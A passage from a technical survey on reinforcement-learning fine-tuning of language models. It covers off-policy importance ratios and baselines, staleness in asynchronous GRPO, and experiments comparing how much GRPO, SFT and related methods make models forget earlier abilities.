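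The importance ratio may nevertheless matter less than clipping in ordinary GRPO. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with responses from older versions of itself. When they removed the ratio from the weights but kept the rule for which tokens to clip, the model learned almost exactly as it did with GRPO. The ratio has little effect inside the usual range of 0.8–1.2, where it changes a weight by at most 20%. Plain REINFORCE, without clipping, collapsed. Widening the range to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without making it unstable, except when all the responses came from the initial model.

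They also derive REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline without assuming on-policy data. Let $\pi_t$ be the model before an update, and consider the objective of maximising reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence to $\pi_t$. At its optimum, the quantity

$$a_i = r_i - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i \mid x)}$$

is the same for all responses to a prompt. A loss can enforce this by adding up the squared differences $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over all pairs in a group, wherever the responses came from. At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, so $a_i = r_i$, and one gradient step on the loss moves the parameters in proportion to

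$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the REINFORCE update with the group mean as the baseline, which is why Yao and colleagues call the method off-policy by nature. The derivation gives the update a meaning on any data, but it doesn't guarantee that repeating the update leads to the best policy. The loss has the right minimum only if the responses cover the possibilities well enough, and the method takes just one step towards that minimum before replacing the objective. The method fails in Yao and colleagues' own three-action example, and they acknowledge that they have no proof of improvement or convergence.

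### A baseline starts to push

On the model's own responses, a baseline has no effect on the average update. On samples from $\mu$, subtracting a baseline $b$ adds an average push on the logit of response $v$ of

$$-b\,\big(\mu(v) - \pi_\theta(v)\big)$$

This is zero only while $\pi_\theta$ equals $\mu$. With the probabilities from the four-answer example and a baseline of 0.4, the extra push on A, B, C and D is (0.065, 0.006, −0.055, −0.016). It raises the probabilities of answers that have become more common since sampling and lowers those of answers that have become rarer. Here it favours the correct answers, but it doesn't depend on the rewards, so it would equally reinforce a drift towards wrong answers.

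*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* states the general rule that a positive baseline pushes the model away from the sampling policy and a negative one pulls it back, in proportion to the forward KL from $\mu$ to the model. Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) uses this pull by setting the baseline somewhat below the average reward. Yao and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a little SFT on all the sampled responses, right or wrong. Cao and colleagues interpret it as pessimism, the practice in offline reinforcement learning of distrusting options with little data. With a lowered baseline, their guarantee no longer requires data that cover every possible policy, and it ensures that the trained model does at least about as well as any policy the data do cover.

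The baseline also sets the balance between correct and incorrect responses. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline $c$ gives correct responses a weight of $1-c$ and incorrect ones a weight of $-(1+c)$. If a share $p$ of the responses is correct, their share of the total weight is

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

In experiments on GSM8K and MATH, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* found the best accuracy when this share was 10% to 20%, whether 10% or 50% of the responses in the dataset were correct. The usual baseline, the average reward $c = 2p-1$, always makes the share exactly 50%, so it was not the best choice on these off-policy data.

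### Wrong responses in a fixed dataset

Negative weights cause a more serious failure. When a wrong response has a weight of −1, each copy of it pushes its logit down by $1 - \pi_\theta$, so the push gets stronger as the response becomes less probable. On-policy training avoids this problem because the model rarely samples a response that has become improbable. The table follows answer C, which made up 40% of the initial model's responses.

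| Probability of C under the current model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from one copy of C | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Average push, fixed dataset with 40% C | −0.24 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Average push, on-policy samples | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

In the fixed dataset, the downward push on C never fades, and the loss has no minimum because the log-probability of C can fall without limit. Correct responses don't have this problem because their push, which is also $1 - \pi_\theta$ but upwards, shrinks as they become more probable.

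*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* showed this failure by training Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own responses to GSM8K questions. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, but then the model collapsed, and by the end most of its responses lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO remained stable but soon stopped improving because most of the data was outside its clipping range.

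The paper's method, TOPR, gives correct responses a weight of 1, as in SFT, and multiplies the weight of each incorrect response by its whole-response importance ratio, capped at 1. When the probability of C has fallen from 0.40 to 0.01, the multiplier is 0.025 and the average push is 0.40 × 0.025 × 0.99, or about 0.01, the same as with on-policy samples. Unlike exact importance weighting, TOPR also lets the model learn quickly from correct responses that it currently gives a low probability.

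In that comparison, TOPR did better than PPO, DPO and training on the correct responses alone. In a run with repeated rounds of sampling, the researchers kept only one correct response per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they drew responses at random. Untruncated importance ratios worked as well as TOPR under the default settings. They damaged the model only when 60% of the responses in the dataset were incorrect and gradient clipping was turned off. Malformed responses then rose to 31%, from 12% before training.

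These responses had at most 512 tokens. The whole-response ratio falls quickly as responses get longer. If each token's ratio is 0.99, their product is about 0.006 after 512 tokens and 0.00004 after 1,000. TOPR would therefore give almost no weight to most long failures, which is safe but loses the information they contain.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports the opposite weakness in token ratios. With very old responses, the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 held back learning, while a range of 0 to 5 restored fast early progress but let training collapse. The paper traces the collapse to tokens with a negative advantage and a low ratio, and locates the harmful updates in the text that follows such a token. This fits the bias of token ratios. After a token that the current model would hardly ever write, the later tokens belong to a partial text it would hardly ever reach, yet their own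 ratios can be close to 1.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) therefore accounts for the preceding tokens when weighting each token. In the paper's more off-policy setting with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method averaged 1.4 points more than M2PO, another method designed for old data. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) instead weakens the penalties on responses that are far from the current policy.

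### Why on-policy training is rarely on-policy

Developers usually train on old responses because they split a large batch into several updates or want to save time. Responses vary greatly in length, and processors sit idle if the program waits for the slowest one. Asynchronous systems avoid this by generating and training at the same time, so the model has often changed by the time a response reaches the training program. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this delay into generation staleness, which builds up while the model is writing a response, and waiting staleness, which builds up while a finished response waits to be used for training. Long responses accumulate more generation staleness because several updates can take place before they end.

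Even without any delay, the generating and training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences add up over a response. If rounding shifted each token's log-probability at random by about 0.01, the log-probability of a 1,000-token response would typically be off by about 0.3, which corresponds to ratios of roughly 0.7 to 1.4. Pardinas and colleagues reduce such errors by using 32-bit numbers in both programs for the last layer, which produces the logits, and 16-bit numbers for the rest of the model.

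Clipping can miss all of these differences if the program compares the wrong probabilities. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes a common setting in verl, an open-source training library, in which the training program recomputes the "old" probabilities just before the update instead of using the ones recorded by the generating software. If the program then makes only one update, the ratio is exactly 1 for every token, however old the response is. In 21 of Pan's runs with delayed sampling, the program never clipped a token. In some of these runs, sampled tokens were, on geometric average, more than a thousand times as probable under the sampling policy as under the trained model.

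### How much staleness training tolerates

Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K and copied its parameters to the software generating the responses only every 64 or 96 updates. The table shows the accuracy in percent after 100 updates for three orderings of the data. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's weight by the ratio of the token's current probability to its recorded probability, with the ratio capped at 2.

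| | Every 64 updates | Every 96 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a working correction | 74.3, 77.8, 77.7 | 11.4, 28.0, 9.9 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 76.3, 78.5, 80.8 | 76.4, 78.1, 78.5 |

The correction made little difference at the shorter interval and prevented a collapse at the longer one. Pan also shows how easily a bug can distort such comparisons. In a separate training program, a faulty queue reused the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates. With this fault, truncated importance sampling ended with a reward of zero, but it reached about 0.70 when every update got a new batch.

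How far the sampling policy is from the current one depends on both its age and the learning rate, because a larger learning rate moves the model further with each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, training Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the MATH dataset with no extra correction for old data. The table gives the number of updates before training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

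| Updates between copies | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate. Runs were stable up to a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed from $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ upwards, so doubling the interval required halving the learning rate. Among runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled that number. A run that improves for longer therefore isn't necessarily stable. To check that the stable runs weren't just slower to collapse, Song and colleagues trained the larger model at an interval of 32 and slightly lower learning rates for about 1,400 updates, and none of the four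 runs collapsed.

The exact agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers could date a collapse only to the next copy of the parameters, so at the longest interval they knew its timing only to within 32 updates, and most settings had a single run. The threshold also doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Pan's uncorrected runs with an interval of 64 had a product of $1.28 \times 10^{-4}$, 40 times the smallest value at which the Llama models collapsed, and still scored 74% to 78% after 100 updates. Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B lasted twice as long as the Llama models at the same learning rate, and they recommend measuring the limit separately for each model and training set-up.

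Damage also grew with the age of the data in other experiments. In *BAPO* (2025), older data made GRPO clip more tokens, lose entropy faster and train less steadily. *GAC* (2026) tested a method that controls how strongly successive gradients align. With this method and a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronised training. Other off-policy methods fell 4 to 5 points short. At a staleness of 32, the new method avoided the collapse that occurred with plain GRPO.

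A short delay seems to do little harm, though the evidence is partly indirect. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, found that 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one version old. The gap disappeared for problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the parameters change and so count as old. The old responses were therefore no worse than fresh ones on equally hard problems, but training on them may still be less effective. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* tested the effect on training by varying the maximum age of the responses it used, and found that a larger limit slowed early learning.

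### Keeping the samples fresh

Discarding responses above a certain age keeps the data closer to the current policy but wastes the computation used to generate them. PipelineRL avoids much of this waste by updating the model's parameters while responses are still being generated. Each unfinished response continues with the updated model, so the beginning of a long response may come from an older version than its end. The final tokens are nearly on-policy, and no processor sits idle until the slowest response finishes. An importance ratio for such a response has to use the probability recorded when each token was generated, since no single version of the model produced the whole response.

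Pardinas and colleagues used PipelineRL to train Apriel-Reasoner on 64 processors, half of them generating text and half updating the model. After 250 updates, or about 36 hours, the model scored higher than its starting point on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, and its responses were 30% to 50% shorter. This shows that the arrangement works for a 15-billion-parameter model, but without a matching run that paused generation for each update, we can't tell whether the remaining staleness reduced accuracy, or by how much.

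## Does training on a model's own responses preserve its earlier abilities?

Generating fresh responses throughout training takes a lot of compute, but it may preserve abilities that the new task doesn't use. Training on a new task can lower a model's accuracy on other tasks, which is called forgetting. In several comparisons, models trained on their own responses forgot far less than models trained with SFT on another model's answers. In some of the same settings, however, a lower learning rate removes most of SFT's forgetting, so the source of the responses explains only part of the difference.

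### What a model loses while it learns a new task

Chen and colleagues trained four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and the number puzzle Countdown. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on the MATH problems and on two safety benchmarks.

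Ordinary SFT trained on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. GRPO sampled five responses per prompt from the current model at every step. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Gain / drop | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
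| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT did best on IFEval, but training with it on any of the three tasks made both models less accurate elsewhere. GRPO never lowered that accuracy by more than 3.4 points. SFT also made the Llama model worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the model won 41.6% of comparisons before training. After SFT it won 23.5%, 11.6% or 0%, depending on the training task, and after GRPO it won between 41% and 43%.

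The Countdown results are hard to interpret. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) points out that the released SFT answers for this task contain no reasoning. A model that learns to write only equations may also stop writing explanations in conversation, so the 0% could reflect a change of format more than a lost ability.

Chen and colleagues also tried one-off rejection sampling, which they call Self-SFT, but it did not reliably protect earlier abilities. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 6.9 points after Self-SFT on IFEval, compared with 26.2 after SFT on the larger model's answers. On MMLU, however, it lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT and 28.9 after ordinary SFT. With GRPO, the losses were 1.6 and 0.3 points, respectively.

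### Fresh responses, penalties and advantages

GRPO differs from SFT in its KL penalty and advantages as well as its data. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues first ran GRPO without the KL penalty. The gains and drops hardly changed, except for the Llama models on IFEval. The researchers then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, and forgetting was similarly low in most cases. This second test is weaker because the models also learned less with REINFORCE, and a model that changes less has less opportunity to forget. The Llama model gained 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

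A more direct test kept the SFT loss and changed only how recently the responses were generated. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts), the current Qwen model generated new responses, and SFT then trained it on the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, this matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses generated during a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Strictly on-policy data therefore don't seem necessary to limit forgetting.

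In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar conclusion with chemistry questions. They compared GRPO, online rejection sampling, SFT and SimPO, a method that trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses. Online rejection sampling preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, although it gives no response a negative weight. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT even though it gives incorrect responses negative weight, so negative weights do not explain why GRPO preserves old abilities better than SFT.

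### A simulation with bell curves

SFT minimises a forward KL and penalised reinforcement learning a reverse KL, and one might expect the mode-covering forward KL to preserve more. Chen and colleagues examine this with distributions over a single number. The target has an old bell curve centred at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new one centred at 3.5, with 25%. The old ability is the overlap between the model $\pi_\theta$ and the old curve $p_{\text{old}}$:

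$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{0.75} \int \min\big(0.75\, p_{\text{old}}(y),\; \pi_\theta(y)\big)\, dy$$

They measure the new ability in the same way. If the model is a single bell curve, it has to move away from the old curve to reach the new one. When the overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, training with the forward KL had reduced the overlap with the old curve by 0.64, and training with the reverse KL had reduced it by 0.70. The forward KL stretches the model across both curves, so the model forgets slightly less.

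The result changes when the model starts with two curves, one near the old position and a spare one at 0.5. Under the reverse KL, the spare curve moves to the new position and the old one stays largely intact. Under the forward KL, all the training samples come from the new curve, so training also shifts probability from the old curve to the spare one, and the old overlap falls by 0.12 at the same gain of 0.9.

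In this run, the learning rate was 0.15 for the forward KL and 0.01 for the reverse KL. At 0.01, the forward KL didn't reach the new curve within 1,000 steps. The reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new curve was 4 to 6 units from the spare one instead of 3.

The simulation models fine-tuning only loosely. A reverse KL heavily penalises samples to which the target gives almost no probability, so the old curve can survive only if the target includes it. In real training, only the KL penalty could add the old abilities to the target, yet GRPO preserved them without that penalty in most of Chen and colleagues' tests. The simulation also has no prompts, so the old and new abilities compete for the same probability. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so training on number puzzles affects its answers to safety questions only through the shared parameters.

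### Distance from the initial model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's responses on the new task. They measure this by the KL divergence from the initial model to the trained one, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

They claim that this number predicts forgetting regardless of the training method, and that reinforcement learning forgets less because it reaches the same accuracy with a smaller divergence. A developer could measure the divergence without any data from the old tasks.

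"RL's Razor" compares GRPO with SFT by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, it tries many learning rates and batch sizes and compares the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old abilities. With GRPO, accuracy on the old tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new one rose. SFT on answers from other sources preserved old abilities less well, most clearly in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones.

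Since such runs are expensive, they studied the relation more closely in a small image classifier. It had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and they continued training it on the digits alone. Any label with the same parity as the digit in the image counted as correct. GRPO rewarded every correct label, while SFT used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit.

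Across hundreds of runs per method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The KL divergence in the reverse direction explained 93%, and measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

They then computed the always-correct label distribution closest to the initial network's and trained on it with SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with GRPO. (The divergence as printed is infinite for any labelling that is always correct, because the initial network gives wrong labels some probability. Counting only the correct labels fixes this.) The target is the initial model's distribution restricted to correct answers, which is also the target of one-off rejection sampling. A fixed dataset can therefore preserve old abilities.

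Self-SFT has the same target, so it is puzzling that it caused so much forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is too little data. The digit task has only ten labels, so samples can represent the whole target, whereas five attempts per prompt cover a tiny part of a language model's possible responses. The model can then memorise those few responses during SFT. The size of the updates may also matter.

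### How well the divergence predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on their own models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. GRPO had the smallest divergences and drops within each task, but the order of the two SFT variants was inconsistent. When the smaller Qwen model was trained on MMLU, Self-SFT produced a lower divergence than ordinary SFT (3.0 versus 9.2) but a larger drop (14.0 points versus 11.9). After GRPO on Countdown, the same model had a divergence of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points.

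*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a clearer exception, in which the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. *TMS*, however, reports that forgetting rose steadily with KL divergence across its methods.

*TMS* also proves a bound, but it applies to prompts from the old task. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where the divergence is from the trained model to the initial one. For example, a divergence of 0.02 on every old prompt limits the change to 20 percentage points. A small divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee such a limit, because the model might behave differently on other prompts. The proposed law is therefore an empirical regularity, and *RL's Razor* acknowledges that the mechanism behind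 it is unknown.

### Does reinforcement learning find the closest solution?

The theoretical argument in *RL's Razor* treats policy-gradient training as a repeated procedure with two steps. It takes the always-correct distribution $q_t$ closest to the current model, which is the model restricted to its correct responses, and then fits the model to it:

$$q_t = \arg\min_{q \text{ always correct}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi)$$

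Under certain conditions, this procedure converges to the always-correct policy closest to the initial model. The proof assumes rewards of 0 and 1, a finite set of responses, and an exponential family of models that includes an always-correct policy. It also assumes that every round fits the model completely, or that the fitting errors across rounds add up to a finite sum. The paper notes that neural networks don't generally form such a family.

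The conclusion can fail for an ordinary policy gradient, which takes one small step per round instead of making a complete fit. In the four-answer example, a complete fit reaches the closest always-correct policy in a single round. Exact REINFORCE in small steps instead approaches a policy that answers only A, which is further from the starting model. SFT on demonstrations that always give B, an answer the model seldom gives, ends further away still.

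### On-policy training from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduce Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which needs only demonstrations. The model writes a response $\hat{y}$ to a prompt. A second copy of the model, the teacher, has the demonstration $y^*$ in its prompt and supplies a next-token distribution at each position of $\hat{y}$. Training moves the model towards these distributions:

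$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big) \right]$$

The teacher's parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average that moves a small fraction of the way towards the model's parameters after each update, 1% or 5% in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. The update has the same form as in SFT with the teacher as the target, but the partial texts come from the model. (The original paper prints the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but its authors later told Joshi and colleagues that they had used the one above.)

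SDFT relies on the model's ability to use an example in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that SDFT gives higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT and causes much less forgetting, including when one model learned several skills in sequence. Related methods show the teacher other information. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), one gives it the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and another gives it feedback such as error messages.

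*TMS* introduces Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, which approximates on-policy data without a reward or a teacher's distributions. The method runs ordinary SFT once, saves ten checkpoints, and has each checkpoint answer every prompt. It then trains the initial model on a mixture of these answers and the original demonstrations, with a weight of 25% on the demonstrations. The table gives results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ARC-Challenge tests science questions, and HotpotQA tests questions that require several facts. Neither was a training task.

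| | MATH (trained) | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0 | 84.1 | 52.6 |
| SFT | 64.6 | 53.2 | 28.2 |
| SFT on the initial model's answers | 60.4 | 64.2 | 39.1 |
| SFT on the final SFT model's answers | 63.1 | 60.8 | 36.2 |
| GRPO | 65.4 | 83.8 | 52.1 |
| Trajectory-Mixed Supervision | 64.9 | 83.1 | 51.4 |

Training on the mixture preserved nearly as much of the model's earlier abilities as GRPO did, although training only on answers from the start or only on answers from the end of the SFT run gave poor results. *TMS* attributes this to targets that stay close to the changing policy. However, the data are off-policy because they came from another run's checkpoints. The mixture also has many different answers per prompt, which makes memorisation harder and could account for part of the benefit.

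### Learning rate and training length

A large enough learning rate can damage any model, so a comparison is fair only if each method has suitable settings. Chen and colleagues therefore tested Self-SFT at a tenth of the default learning rate. This reduced forgetting, but the model missed the target accuracy even after training for ten epochs instead of two.

Joshi and colleagues repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments and reached a different conclusion. They still used the larger model's answers for SFT, but lowered the learning rate by a factor of five to ten and the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32. The table shows gains and drops in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

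| Gain / drop | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The new settings removed over 80% of the forgetting in every case. SFT matched GRPO on the larger model's MMLU run, but the smaller model still forgot clearly less with GRPO. Joshi and colleagues searched for good SFT settings but used one GRPO recipe per experiment, so further tuning might improve GRPO too.

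The batch size helps explain why Chen and colleagues' own test failed. Cutting it from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many updates in the same two epochs. In the MMLU run with the larger model, each update used a fifth of the original learning rate, so the learning rates added up to 1.6 times the original total. The model learned more and forgot less, which suggests that the size of individual updates had caused the forgetting.

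The original comparison may also have been less even than it appeared. Chen and colleagues' appendix gives a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the larger models. Joshi and colleagues took their SFT rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ from the released training script and measured a drop of 33.0 points on MMLU, close to the published 38.5. Chen and colleagues therefore probably ran SFT at ten times the rate stated in their appendix.

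Learning rates don't explain all the differences between results. *RL's Razor* tested SFT rates from $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$, and SFT still caused substantial forgetting whenever it reached high accuracy on the chemistry questions, in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which is within that range. It gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on earlier abilities. They also had difficulty reproducing the amount of forgetting that the SDFT paper reports for SFT, and they don't know why.

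Longer training can also bring a small gain on one benchmark and a larger loss on another. In one SFT run in *TMS*, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 61.2% to 62.4% on MATH between steps 2,000 and 5,000, but fell from 49.5% to 45.2% on ARC-Challenge. By step 500, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge had fallen from 66.9% to 59.1%. Stopping then would have avoided about two thirds of the total loss on ARC-Challenge, but accuracy on MATH had reached only 52.5%.

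Training on a model's own responses may allow larger update steps without more forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the forgetting in each update that depends on the learning rate times the square root of the training loss. A model's own responses usually have a low loss, since it samples probable tokens most often. If another model's answers had four times that loss, SFT on them would need half the learning rate to keep the same bound.

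Joshi and colleagues' comparison of SFT with SDFT fits this explanation. SDFT caused little forgetting over a wider range of learning rates than SFT, but at high rates it also caused severe forgetting. The researchers then chose each method's settings by the sum of its accuracy on the new task and its average accuracy on old ones. The table gives gains and drops for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Gain / drop | Chemistry | Tool use | Bar exam questions |
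|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 28.5 / 2.8 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| SDFT | 37.0 / 3.2 | 28.5 / 2.1 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT were about equal on chemistry and tool use, and SDFT was better on the legal questions. When a drop of at most 3 points was allowed, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the legal questions and SFT gained 7.3. SDFT took about 1.9 times as much computation to train as SFT.

In these runs, the model's forgetting was mostly on tasks that require a written response, such as code or mathematics. At the highest learning rate, accuracy on such tasks fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tasks with fixed answer options. The model may therefore still have much of the knowledge but fail to produce a usable answer.

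The choice of teacher also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which comes from the same family as the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen model even did better than the models trained by reinforcement learning. However, the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so it also had more abilities to lose.

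### Forgetting in released models

Developers usually combine several stages of training and tune them for general ability, so laboratory comparisons may exaggerate the forgetting in released models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks. Average accuracy can hide forgetting because new correct answers offset lost ones, so the study counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, then subtracted the number that lucky guesses would explain.

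With $k$ answer options and accuracies of $a$ before and $a'$ after training, that correction is

$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

Suppose a model falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options and gains no new correct answers. Guessing accounts for 2 of the 10 points, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. (The paper gives about 6 for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models on reasoning, by SFT or reinforcement learning, greatly improved mathematics and logic and usually caused little forgetting. One exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, where forgetting was high even though training included GRPO.

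Harmon and colleagues don't report SFT and reinforcement learning separately, because they found similar patterns of forgetting for both. The models they compared differ in data, size and training recipe, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect of on-policy data. But drops of 30 points or more, like those in Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, are not typical of the released models that Harmon and colleagues tested.

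## How much of the difference is due to the source of the responses alone?

The experiments on forgetting compared whole training methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the source, and a lower learning rate removed much of SFT's disadvantage. The same problem affects the well-known claim that SFT memorises its training data while reinforcement learning acquires rules that generalise to new situations. To measure the effect of the source alone, researchers have to change only where the responses come from. They can do this in distillation, where a larger model provides the training signal. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, the source mattered less than comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning suggest.

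### The claim that SFT memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that processes text and images, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always states the rule. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through real city streets. It gives its turns as compass directions ("north") in training and as relative directions ("left") in the test.

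The researchers first trained briefly with SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using equal computation for each. The table gives the success rate for GeneralPoints and the share of correct steps for V-IRL, both in percent and under the new rules.

| | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
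| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The pattern was similar when the rules stayed the same and the images changed. After training on black cards, success on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with PPO and fell to 13.7% with SFT. On routes in cities around the world, success rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with PPO and fell to 11.1% with SFT. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so these changes amount to 11 more routes completed with PPO and one fewer with SFT.

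The two methods differed in much more than the source of the responses. SFT imitated a single correct answer to each prompt and had a target for every token. In GeneralPoints, PPO received one reward per attempt, between −3 and +5, so it could also penalise mistakes. The model trained by PPO could try up to five times, with its earlier attempts and the checker's messages about them added to the prompt. Chu and colleagues tried several learning rates for SFT on the version of GeneralPoints with images, but they compared them by success under the training rule. Their search therefore doesn't show whether SFT with a lower learning rate would have preserved the ability to follow a different rule.

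With the same amount of computation, PPO gained 0.48 percentage points under the new card rule when the model had one attempt and 5.99 points when it had ten. Practice in correcting answers therefore accounts for much of PPO's gain, but it doesn't explain why SFT made the model worse. The researchers also ran SFT on sequences that contained errors and the checker's messages, and accuracy under the new rule still fell. They conclude that SFT itself causes the memorisation, whatever the data, but all the training data in this test used the same card rule.

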